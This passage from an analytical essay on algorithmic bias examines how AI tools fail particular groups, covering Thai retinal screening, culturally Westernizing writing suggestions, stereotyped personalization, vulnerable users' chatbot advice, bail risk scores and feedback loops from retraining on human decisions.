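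The argument from choice also fails when one person's decision harms someone else. Amazon once decided where to offer free same-day delivery partly by where many people subscribed to its Prime service. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes how this left out neighborhoods where most residents were Black, even some that were surrounded by areas with the service. Subscribers in those neighborhoods had made the same choice as subscribers elsewhere but got less for it because fewer of their neighbors had subscribed. Patients in a clinic that used Groh's system would have even less say, because the doctor decides what to do with its suggestion.

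Distrust is the hardest reason to classify. A Black host who has lost bookings because of guests' prejudice may have good grounds to doubt a pricing tool from the same platform. Refusing to use it is then both a reasonable free choice and a consequence of earlier unfairness. It seems wrong to blame the algorithm for that refusal, but also wrong for the company to ignore it.

To find out which reason applies, Airbnb could send a random selection of hosts a clear estimate of what they would earn with the tool, and compare their adoption with that of other hosts. If the racial gap in adoption closed, poor information was the main cause, and leaving hosts without the estimate would be hard to defend. If the gap persisted among hosts who understood the estimate and stood to gain, the company would have to ask them why. Promoting an adviser like the Kenyan one in the same way would be a mistake,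 at least until its makers had found a way to stop weaker businesses from losing money with it.

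## Cultural needs the designers did not foresee

A system can work as its designers intended and still disadvantage people whose values, customs, language or institutions differ from those the designers assumed. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a game that teaches mathematics and rewards pupils who compete and play for themselves. Pupils from a culture that discourages competition and prizes cooperation may hold back or lose interest, and so learn less than classmates who enjoy winning.

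The game has the same rules for every pupil and adds up every score correctly. The disadvantage is still systematic, because it would fall on the same kind of pupil in every lesson. It also seems unfair, since enjoying competition has nothing to do with learning fractions. However, Friedman and Nissenbaum had no test results from such pupils, and their example relies on a generalization about a whole culture. Some children from that culture will love to compete, and a teacher who took the game away because of their background would make a new mistake. Attempts to adapt AI to culture face the same problem.

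### How mismatches arise

When users leave something unsaid, an AI system often fills the gap with whatever was most common in its training data, and this default suits some users less well than others. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models the effect on different users. Suppose an AI's standard email is slightly wrong for Ann, but correcting it would take more effort than it is worth, so she sends it. Ben's taste is less common, so he spends five minutes on instructions. Carla would need twenty minutes to explain what she wants but could write the email herself in fifteen, so she doesn't use the AI. Users benefit less from the same tool the further their preferences are from its default. The paper's model assumes that users know what they want and rationally weigh the effort against the benefit. Real users may also accept a default because they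 don't notice it.

An answer can also be correct under one law or religion and wrong under another. In most of India, for example, inheritance law depends on the family's religion. When a Hindu father dies without a will, his daughters receive the same share as his sons. Under Muslim personal law, a daughter generally receives half as much as a son. A chatbot that gives either rule without asking which applies will mislead some users, but a test with a single answer key will mark the answer correct.

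Language models can also miss cultural needs when they give health advice. *CCBENCH* (2026) tests them on health questions from fictional Afghan, Nepali and Māori users who only hint at whether they follow their community's norms. The models did well when a user seemed not to follow the norms, since they only had to leave those norms out of their answers. They rarely picked up on hints that a user did follow them.

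Translation does not remove cultural mismatches. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) had a model write medical consultations in a mix of Hindi and English, without any cultural instructions. The patients it wrote used English clinical terms spelled in Hindi script, whereas a real patient would be more likely to describe "burning in the chest". *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) warns that a Spanish-language service for Latin American users may express emotion less appropriately than an English one. Both results come from text that models generated in tests, so they suggest where real users might have trouble but not how often.

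Finally, a system may depend on equipment, lighting or internet connections that some places lack.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors do not catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google had built a system that detected the eye disease with over 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

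In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how the system would fit into nurses' work. They visited 11 clinics over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans, and as a precaution it rejected any picture below a set standard. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. If nurses took one picture of each eye, between a fifth and two-fifths of patients would have had at least one picture rejected.

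Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a considerable burden for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The system also had to upload each picture, and where the internet was slow, patients who had arrived at 6 a.m. sat waiting. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

The nurses also saw advantages. Some hoped to learn from the system, and others wanted it to back up their own readings when doctors dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede, the lead researcher, explains that the team changed the rule for rejected pictures. Eye specialists now reviewed them together with the patient's records, and patients no longer automatically had to travel.

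The model itself seems to have been sound. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy in a study of 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020. But *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 comment in The Lancet Digital Health, observes that slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

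Beede and colleagues did not compare outcomes between groups of patients, so their study is strong evidence of how the harm arises but not of its size. It also does not show that patients were worse off overall than when they had to wait weeks for an answer. It does show why the laboratory result was a poor guide to how the system would work in clinics. A strict standard for image quality protects patients from wrong readings, but in a dark room it mostly produces referrals, which are hardest on poorer patients.

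### The same suggestions for Indian and American writers

A rejected photograph is easy to notice, but a writer who accepts a fluent suggestion may never notice that it came from another culture's defaults. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested the effects of such suggestions in an experiment described in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), which they presented at a conference in 2025.

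Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their country since birth. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English, one each about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. As these participants typed, a few suggested words appeared in gray, and they could press a key to accept them or keep typing. The others wrote without AI.

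| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per piece without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per piece with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Reduction in time | 35% | 30% |
| Average share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Average share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |

The difference in time saved could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that the AI benefited Americans more, because Americans gained more from each suggestion they accepted. They calculated this gain as writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted, and counted only pieces with seven or fewer accepted suggestions.

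This measure gives lower scores to people who accept more suggestions, even when each suggestion helps them equally. Suppose two people would each need 200 seconds to write 60 words, and every suggestion saves them 10 seconds. One accepts two suggestions, finishes in 180 seconds and scores 0.17 words per second per suggestion. The other accepts six, finishes in 140 seconds and scores 0.07. Since Indians accepted more suggestions, they would tend to score lower even if the suggestions suited them just as well.

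Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians modified suggestions in more of their pieces (63.5%, compared with 59.4%), which would suggest a worse fit. But they tested this difference on 100 artificial samples drawn repeatedly from the same data, and drawing enough such samples can make almost any difference look significant. The spread of the samples suggests that the difference could be chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that Indians gained less time or had to work harder to gain it.

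The evidence that their writing changed is better. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between Indian and American pieces rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Some of this rise was not specific to either culture, because the AI also made people within each country write more alike. To find the direction of the shift, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI users in each country with non-users in the other. With AI, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations toward the Americans' natural style, while Americans' writing moved 0.12 toward the Indians'. Both shifts are small. The tests also treated thousands of overlapping pairs of essays as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they should in a study of 118 people.

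Agarwal and colleagues then trained a simple program to tell Indian writers from American ones. It was right 90.6% of the time for pieces written without AI and 83.5% for pieces written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, close to the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". Better grammar does not seem to explain the drop, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries. Vocabulary may partly explain it, because Indians repeated words more than Americans did when writing without AI. This difference disappeared with AI because Indians repeated words less, while the Americans' repetition did not change.

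The content changed too. One participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Sushi, which the AI often suggested, was the favorite food in three Indian essays with AI and in none without it. Among Indians, 54% chose an Indian public figure without AI and 44% with it. These numbers are too small to show that the AI changed anyone's preferences, and the share who wrote about Christmas barely differed.

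### What a test of the model alone would have missed

A tester who examined the suggestions without any users could have found that the model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, since Agarwal and colleagues noticed its Western defaults before the experiment began. But the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, so it would probably have passed the test if the prompts had mentioned that the writer was Indian.

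The program had the most trouble telling the two groups of writers apart in the emails. Yet the emails would have looked even safer, because the most common suggestions included phrases like "a two-week leave", which Agarwal and colleagues describe as generic.

The effect depends on which suggestions people accept and how they would have written without them, and a record of the model's output contains neither. To detect the shift, the researchers needed the log of accepted suggestions and a group of Indians who wrote without AI.

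The shift is a bias if writers lose a style that they value or that their readers expect, since Americans using the same tool do not suffer that disadvantage. It is only a disparity if the writers wanted the change. An Indian employee who writes to American clients might be glad to sound more American, and the experiment did not measure whether participants liked the result. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a direct, informal email could cause conflict with a boss who expects formality, but no boss read the emails in the experiment.

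### Mismatched drafts in Japanese and English

All the Indian participants wrote in English, so some of the effect might come from using a second language. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write in their native languages. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor: one without AI, one with a direct AI draft and one with a deferential AI draft. In a request for leave to attend a wedding, the direct draft described missing it as "truly not an option for me", while the deferential one included the sentence "I apologize for this selfish request".

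The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of deference. Without AI, Japanese participants used more of them than Americans did. Japanese participants' emails had 3.70 fewer per 100 words with the direct draft than without AI, while the deferential draft changed the count by only 0.23. For Americans, the deferential draft raised the count by 4.90, and the direct draft changed it by only 0.53.

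Sakai and colleagues conclude that culturally mismatched drafts have more influence. But participants took around 90% of their final text from the draft, whatever its style. In that case,

change in style ≈ 0.9 × (style of the draft − writer's own style)

A draft that differs more from a person's own style then produces a larger change, even if the person treats all drafts alike. The result is therefore better evidence that people edit very little than that mismatched drafts are especially persuasive. This still matters because it means many people won't correct a mismatch even in an email to their boss.

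The shifts are probably smaller in everyday use. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that differed most in style, and the models they used (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) all wrote more deferentially when the prompt was in Japanese. The analysis also excluded anyone who had not asked for both drafts, which was 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Some of those Americans said they wanted to express themselves in their own words.

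### Evidence from everyday use

Participants in these experiments were not writing to a real boss. There is much less evidence from real use of language models outside the United States and Europe. *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) draws on 238 unedited prompts collected from 40 professionals in Indian cities. Real prompts, with their typing errors and informal language, are better evidence of how people use a chatbot than survey answers are. But these users all spoke English, and the prompts alone cannot show whether the chatbot's answers suited them.

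The trial with Kenyan business owners also involved real use and measured revenues and profits, but it was not designed to separate a cultural mismatch from the other reasons why advice might fail. It is fairly clear that models have culturally specific defaults and that people often accept them, but nobody has established how much this harms users in daily life.

### When adaptation becomes stereotyping

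The obvious remedy is to tell the system about the user's background. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, using 1,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs and values. Seven language models answered 55 of the survey's questions, first with no information about the person and then with a profile listing attributes such as age, education, occupation and continent.

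The profile brought five of the seven models' answers closer to the real person's. GPT-5.1's average correlation rose only slightly, from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of the person's demographic group. A random member of the same group would be closer than the person about 50% of the time. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models replace individuals with stereotypes.

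This is a harsh measure, because any cautious guess from a profile will look like a stereotype. Suppose half of a group answers 2 on a five-point scale and half answers 4. A model that knows only which group someone belongs to can guess 3 and never be off by more than one point. That guess matches the group's average, although nobody in the group gave that answer. The result may therefore be due less to a fault in the models than to how little information a profile contains about a person. The effect on the user is the same, because advice for the average member of a group may suit none of its members.

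Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments, in which the user's background came out gradually. GPT-5.1's answers became less stereotyped, with its figure falling from 80.8% to 32.4%. However, they also matched the real people less well, with correlations of 0.539 and 0.574, both lower than when the model had no information about those people.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that personalization is more biased when a system learns about a user's background from explicit statements of identity than from subtler cues. It also cites earlier evidence that tailoring answers to social groups can make those answers more helpful. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) summarizes research in which cultural prompts produced more diverse answers but only limited gains in matching people's values.

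### Disagreement within a culture

Adapting an AI system to a country's culture also assumes that people there share one. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked five people from each of five regions of India 611 questions about everyday life. They counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, but they gave the same answer to only 52 of them (39.4%). For the most common gift for new parents, for example, the consensus was jewelry in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West.

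Five people are too few to represent a region of India, and the scoring was strict enough to count "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive fabrics. Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions that both had answered. But participants within a region also disagreed. In the East, they reached a consensus on only 54% of the 515 questions on which at least one region had reached one.

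Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight language models multiple-choice questions about India without naming a region. The models chose answers from the North and Central regions 30% to 40% more often than if they had chosen evenly among regions. An assistant that switches from American to "Indian" defaults might therefore serve a user in Delhi better but still be wrong for one in Kolkata. Naming the region helped only partly. The models' answers were fully correct for 13% to 21% of questions, and most of the rest were partly correct.

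### Guessing or asking

Defenders of adaptation can reply that a system without it also makes assumptions about people, because it treats everyone as a member of the default culture. In the example of the Japanese and American emails, an assistant that gave everyone direct drafts would shift the Japanese participants' style by 3.70 and the Americans' by 0.53. If it instead guessed each user's culture and was right 90% of the time, the average size of the shift would fall to about 0.6 for the Japanese and rise to about 1.0 for the Americans. The shifts would be much more even, but the remaining harm would fall on the people the assistant misjudged, such as an American with a Japanese name. They may reasonably feel insulted as well as badly served.

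The alternative is to let users say what they want. Agarwal and colleagues call for more "friction", meaning that an application should interrupt users to have them configure it, for instance by uploading samples of their writing. Castro and colleagues recommend less friction, because in their model people accept a poor default when explaining themselves takes too much effort. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because a single request for writing samples takes a little effort at the start and saves the user from repeating the same instructions every day.

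Writing samples also avoid much of the problem with stereotypes, since a Japanese employee who writes bluntly would get blunt drafts. But neither team tested the idea with users, and some people will skip the request or have no samples they want to share. Samples would not help the family with the inheritance question, because the assistant has to ask about their religion. It can only ask if its designers, or the model itself, have recognized that the answer depends on religion.

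## Personal needs the designers did not foresee

Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a bank installing a cash machine with written instructions in a neighborhood where most people cannot read. The machine gives everyone the same instructions and pays the right sum to anyone who follows them, but most residents would need help to get their own money. The designers took for granted that users could read, so residents who cannot are at a disadvantage even if their values are not unusual and they speak the language of the instructions.

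A blind customer in a wealthy suburb faces the same obstacle, though few neighbors share it. A design that suits most people can also fail someone who is ill, old, poor or in a crisis, and average success rates don't show such failures. Suppose one machine fails at random on 3% of attempts, while another always works for 98% of customers and never works for the other 2%. A bank that compared only success rates would choose the second machine, even though some customers could never use it.

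### Two points for having no address

Kentucky's bail checklist, whose recommendations judges often overrode, included a question about whether the defendant had a verified local address and had lived in the area for the past 12 months. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a "no" added 2 points. Lacking a verified means of support added 1 more, so a homeless defendant with no income started with 3.

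Those points alone left a person in the low-risk band, but they could move someone near a boundary into a higher band. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2), a felony conviction (1) and a settled address scored 12, a moderate risk. From June 2011, that score brought a recommendation of release without money bail. Without a settled address, the same defendant scored 14, a high risk, and lost the recommendation. Albright found that the recommendation made judges more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

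The question grouped someone sleeping in a shelter with a nurse who had moved to Kentucky eight months earlier and a tenant whose address the officer could not verify. It may still have helped to predict missed court dates on average. But Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Kentucky site of a bail charity called the Bail Project, told The Intercept that her homeless clients returned to court when the charity helped them, and that the algorithm would not show this.

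If she is right, the missing address partly measured an obstacle that a court could remove, perhaps with reminders or a ride. The checklist counted it just as it counted a criminal record. Once such help was available, the same 2 points would become less accurate, even though nobody had changed the checklist. However, the article gives no figures for how many clients returned, and a charity can choose whom it helps. Parrish-Wright was also speaking in 2020, seven years after Kentucky replaced this checklist. Her account is a good reason to doubt the address item, but it does not show how often the item was wrong.

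### One answer, different risks

A chatbot's answer can also be helpful to most users but dangerous for a few. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), which introduces a test of user-specific safety, gives the example of someone asking what dose of a sleeping pill is dangerous. A factual answer helps most people avoid an accident, but it could endanger someone who is suicidal. A tester who sees only the question and the answer cannot tell whether the user is suicidal.

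Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much this matters. They wrote six questions on each of eight themes in health and personal finance, such as managing debt. People with professional experience in those fields then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time, answered the questions without any information about the clients.

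Another language model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, health advice dropped to about 4, while financial advice scored about the same as it did for a generic user. For the least vulnerable clients, the advice scored at least as high as it did for a generic user.

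Some of this drop follows from the study's design. The professionals had to describe the risks that bad advice posed to each client before they filled in the profile, so the vulnerable clients were people for whom bad advice was likely to be dangerous. No human experts checked the ratings, and the exact size of the drop could change with a different judge. Its direction is more convincing because the same answers were rated both times.

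### What people tell a chatbot

Users may not be able to close this gap by mentioning whatever is relevant. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. Even with five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable clients rose only from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating.

People seem likely to mention the personal information that matters most for safe advice. For each theme, 100 regular users of language models ranked 14 kinds of personal information by how likely they would be to include each one, and ten professionals ranked the same list by importance for safe advice. On average, the two groups' top-five lists shared 4.5 items for health and 3.75 for finance. The problem may be that five facts are too few to describe someone with several problems at once. However, these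 users only said what they would disclose, and real questions may contain less.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, tested six models on 14,000 scenarios, with and without a user profile of up to ten attributes, including age, finances, health and emotional state. GPT-4o, which scored the responses, always saw the profile. When the models saw it too, their average score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

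Part of that rise was almost inevitable. The score averaged three ratings, including one for how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances, and a model that can see those circumstances will usually give a more fitting answer. The ratings seem sound, since they closely matched human ratings on a sample of 350 cases.

Half of the scenarios came from Reddit posts, mostly in advice forums. Wu and colleagues kept only posts that revealed at least seven of the ten attributes, which were just 0.4% of those they had collected. Some of the others may not have been requests for advice, but the figure suggests that people rarely volunteer anything close to a full profile. This may be especially hard for people with health questions. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (2026) points out that they are often tired, sick or cognitively impaired,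 and may leave out personal details by accident or on purpose.

Telling an AI system about a personal circumstance may also do little to change its answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Some of the invented patients said they had no insurance, no transport or no time off work, which had no significant effect on how urgently the service told them to seek care. That seems right for urgency, since a heart attack is an emergency whether or not the patient has a car. But a patient without a car also needs to know how to reach the hospital, and the test did not measure whether the service helped with this, because it recorded only which of four levels of urgency the service chose.

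### How the message is written

Models also react to the way people write, even when it has no medical meaning. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed each of 208 patient messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or "colorful" (more dramatic), and added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces. They also put whole messages in lowercase or uppercase. GPT-4 and three smaller models then gave advice on the original and changed messages.

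A model can give different advice when it answers the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation from their results. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points, for advice on whether patients should look after themselves at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to home care | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
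| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Typing errors often changed the advice, but the shift toward home care was too small to be statistically significant. A dramatic tone had the largest effect. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the increase in patients who got too little care.

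When messages contained extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. After most of the changes, models were also more likely to wrongly tell women that they did not need to see a clinician. Similar gaps appeared when Gourabathina and colleagues removed all mention of gender and sorted patients by the gender that each model guessed. Removing gender from a message may therefore not protect a patient whose writing a model associates with women.

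The evidence about other groups is weaker. The researchers used typing errors and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little computer experience, but no such people wrote the messages. Real patients with limited English make other kinds of mistakes and might leave out symptoms. A small language model rewrote the tone and classified the advice, and could have made errors in both.

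### Newer models

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models and human doctors, confirmed that style matters but did not confirm that it leads to less care. Ten physicians judged cases in their original and rewritten forms, and none saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians on the original cases (91.7%, compared with 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the tone was colorful, much more than theirs did. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise reports that models changed their advice with gender and style more than clinicians did.

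This time, however, the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and rewriting the messages often made this worse. A patient who writes dramatically might get needless tests instead of being wrongly told to stay home. Either error can be unfair if it repeatedly affects people with the same writing style, but correcting one could make the other worse.

A rewrite could also have changed the medical facts by accident, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5, an open model, lost 13. This is good evidence that the models reacted to style. It is not a fair comparison with the physicians, because choosing cases where their advice stayed the same left little room for their accuracy to change.

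The models in the follow-up date from 2024 and 2025. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* includes a milder test of six later models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers rewrote 60 formal cases in a patient's voice while keeping every fact. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.4% when the models had to answer with a letter, but fell from 80.6% to 78.7% when they answered freely. These small, opposite changes suggest that ordinary patient language no longer affects accuracy much. The rewritten messages were fluent and complete, though, so the test provides little evidence about people who write in a panic or struggle to write at all.

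### When one person's harm counts as bias

Suppose a health chatbot tells everyone who asks about diet to eat less salt, which is sound advice for most people. One user has Addison's disease, a hormone disorder that affects roughly one person in 10,000 and can make the body lose too much salt. She follows the advice and ends up in the hospital. It is harder to say in this case whether the system is biased or has just failed one person.

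Whether the missing warning is a random error or a systematic fault depends on what would happen to the next person with the disease. If the user had mentioned her disease, and the chatbot usually warns people who do but left the warning out by chance, that would be a random error. If the chatbot never gives the warning, the harm is systematic, even if she is the only person it has hurt so far. A tester could ask her question 20 times. One missing warning would suggest a random error, and 19 would suggest a systematic fault.

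The harm must also be unfair. No advice suits everybody, so if every missing exception counted as bias, all general advice would be biased. To judge unfairness, it seems reasonable to ask how serious the harm is and how much preventing it would burden other users. A sentence about Addison's disease takes a few seconds to read and could keep someone out of the hospital, whereas a list of every food that has given someone a mild rash would make the answer useless. Under this test, the missing salt warning counts as bias but most missing exceptions do not.

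Failures with different causes can also add up to bias. One user cannot afford the recommended food, another cannot read the answer, and a third has a rare disease. Each fault affects few people, but the same people often have several such needs. If each need independently brings a 5% chance of harmful advice, a person with six needs has a 26% chance of harm. Harm that repeatedly falls on people who are poor, ill and alone is systematic for them as a group, whereas harm spread evenly across all users makes the system unreliable but not biased.

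Real cases are often hard to classify because their causes are unclear. The Intercept describes a Kentucky man who spent six months in jail because he could not pay $15,000 bail. The article attributes his moderate risk rating partly to his lack of an official local address. But he was arrested around 2018, when the checklist with the address question was no longer in use. The 2011 law also recommended release without money bail for people at moderate risk, so the judge's decision may have harmed him more than the tool did.

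### Privacy and the need for context

A chatbot could avoid many of these failures if it knew more about its users, but they may have good reasons not to share personal information. A record of someone's debts, illnesses or suicidal thoughts could leak, or an abusive partner could find it on a shared phone. Such exposure would often do the most harm to the people who would benefit most from telling the chatbot.

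One way to weigh the two is to ask about a circumstance only if

p × h > c

where p is the chance that it applies to the user, h is the harm that knowing about it would prevent, and c is the cost to the user of being asked, including the loss of privacy. If one user in 10,000 has Addison's disease, it makes sense to ask everyone about it only if the harm prevented is more than 10,000 times the cost of the question. If a user writes that life has become pointless, the chance of suicidal thoughts is much higher and the possible harm is death, so asking is easy to justify.

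Wu and colleagues built a system that chooses its questions in a similar way. It finds earlier questions that resemble the user's and looks up which personal facts most improved the answers to them. It asks for one fact at a time and stops when it estimates that it has enough information. After 2.7 questions on average, safety scores were up to 31.6% higher than without any personal information. That would be a large gain for little disclosure, but the facts came from prepared profiles, and a real person might lie or refuse to answer.

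Storing what users say would spare them from repeating it, but extra information can also mislead a model. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that remembered personal details can make a harmful request look legitimate. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with an invented patient who had suicidal thoughts. It displayed a message about crisis help in all 16 tests, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger. Chatbots may still give such patients sensible advice in their answers. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots recognized 96.2% of psychiatric emergencies, and most of their errors were to recommend more urgent care than necessary.

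A chatbot can often avoid collecting the information by including the exception in its answer, as in "Eat less salt, unless you have Addison's disease." The user can then apply the private fact without revealing it. Models already do something like this. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, about 60% of free-form answers made the advice depend on something the model did not know, such as a blood sugar reading.

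But such warnings give the user more to do. Bean's participants often overlooked correct suggestions from a model. A person who reads poorly, or is too distressed to work through several conditions, is much like a customer who cannot read the instructions on a cash machine. For these users, one simple question may be worth the loss of privacy, especially if the chatbot does not store the answer.

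Developers can use invented profiles, like those of Kempermann and colleagues, to test for known needs without collecting data from real users or exposing anyone's private information. But these profiles include only needs that someone has already thought of, and developers may not learn of others until users report them.

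## How users' choices change the system and its users

When a user overrides a recommendation, that decision can affect later cases, because developers may retrain the system on its users' decisions. Working with a system can also change how people judge cases on their own. Both are feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data or the people that shape its later outputs. These loops can turn a modest adherence gap into a large one, even if nobody's attitudes get worse.

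### Retraining on decisions: a worked example

In the earlier example of selective adherence, a tool recommended release for 70% of defendants in both groups, and judges ended up releasing 69% of group A and 54% of group B. Suppose the developer now retrains the tool to reproduce those decisions. It will recommend release for 69% of group A and 54% of group B. If judges' adherence rates stay the same, the next release rates are

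group A: 0.20 + 0.7 × (share recommended for release)

group B: 0.05 + 0.7 × (share recommended for release)

The developer then retrains the tool on the new decisions, and so on.

| Round of decisions | Group A released | Group B released | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 54.0% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 68.3% | 42.8% | 25.5 |
| 3 | 67.8% | 35.0% | 32.8 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 25.6% | 41.6 |
| 10 | 66.8% | 18.2% | 48.6 |
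| Long run | 66.7% | 16.7% | 50.0 |

The process settles when judges release the same share of a group as the tool recommends. With a and b again standing for the adherence rates for "release" and "detain" recommendations, this happens at

long-run release rate = (1 − b) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

For group B, judges override 5% of "detain" recommendations and 25% of "release" recommendations, so the rate is 5/30, or one in six. This rate depends only on how often judges override each type of recommendation. The tool's original, equal recommendations no longer affect it, and the defendants' behavior never did.

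By then the tool would also look well calibrated to its users. It would recommend release for a sixth of group B, and judges would release the same share, because they would override as many recommendations for release as against it.

By the same arithmetic, a gap can also shrink. If the tool started out biased but judges followed its recommendations at group A's rates for everyone, the gap would shrink to 70% of its previous size each round and eventually vanish. If judges followed every recommendation, the gap would stay the same. Participants in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues came close to following every recommendation when the system was moderately biased, so a model retrained on their choices would have kept roughly the bias it started with.

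### Where the example departs from real systems

The example assumes that the tool can distinguish the two groups, directly or through information such as home address. If it could not, it would recommend release equally often for both. With groups of equal size, the gap would stay at 15 points, but the overall release rate would fall from 61.5% to 41.7%.

It also assumes that each new version is trained only on the latest decisions. If half the training data always came from records in which both groups had a 70% release rate, the gap would settle at 23 points instead of 50.

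Another doubtful assumption is that judges would keep following the tool's recommendations at the same rate. They might lose faith in a tool that recommends detention for five out of six people in group B, or they might come to see this as normal. Even small changes in this rate would matter. If judges followed 98% of "detain" recommendations for group B instead of 95%, the group's long-run release rate would be 7.4%.

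Real systems most often break the assumption that developers train the tool on decisions. Tools for pretrial release usually predict an outcome, such as a missed court date, and learn from what defendants did. A judge's unfair refusal to release someone therefore removes a case from the data, because nobody can see whether a detained person would have come to court, but it does not teach the tool that the person was dangerous. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the parallel example of a lender whose later data include only the loans it approved. The pretrial tool would learn less about group B, and might learn something false if judges released people for reasons missing from its data, but it would not simply copy the gap in the judges' decisions.

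The 50-point gap therefore illustrates the risk of one practice and doesn't predict what will happen in courts. A hiring tool that learned from recruiters' shortlists would be closer to the example. Some apparent outcomes are also partly decisions. Allegheny County's tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which officials and courts decide, and an arrest requires a police officer to be there.

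### Predictions that change what they predict

Retraining on outcomes does not help if the prediction changes the outcome, an effect researchers call performativity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model.

Some performative predictions make themselves come true. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges an applicant more interest because a model predicts a high risk of default, and the extra interest makes the loan harder to repay. Other predictions prevent the outcome they predict, as when a model predicts that a patient will return to the hospital, so the hospital gives the patient extra care and the patient stays well.

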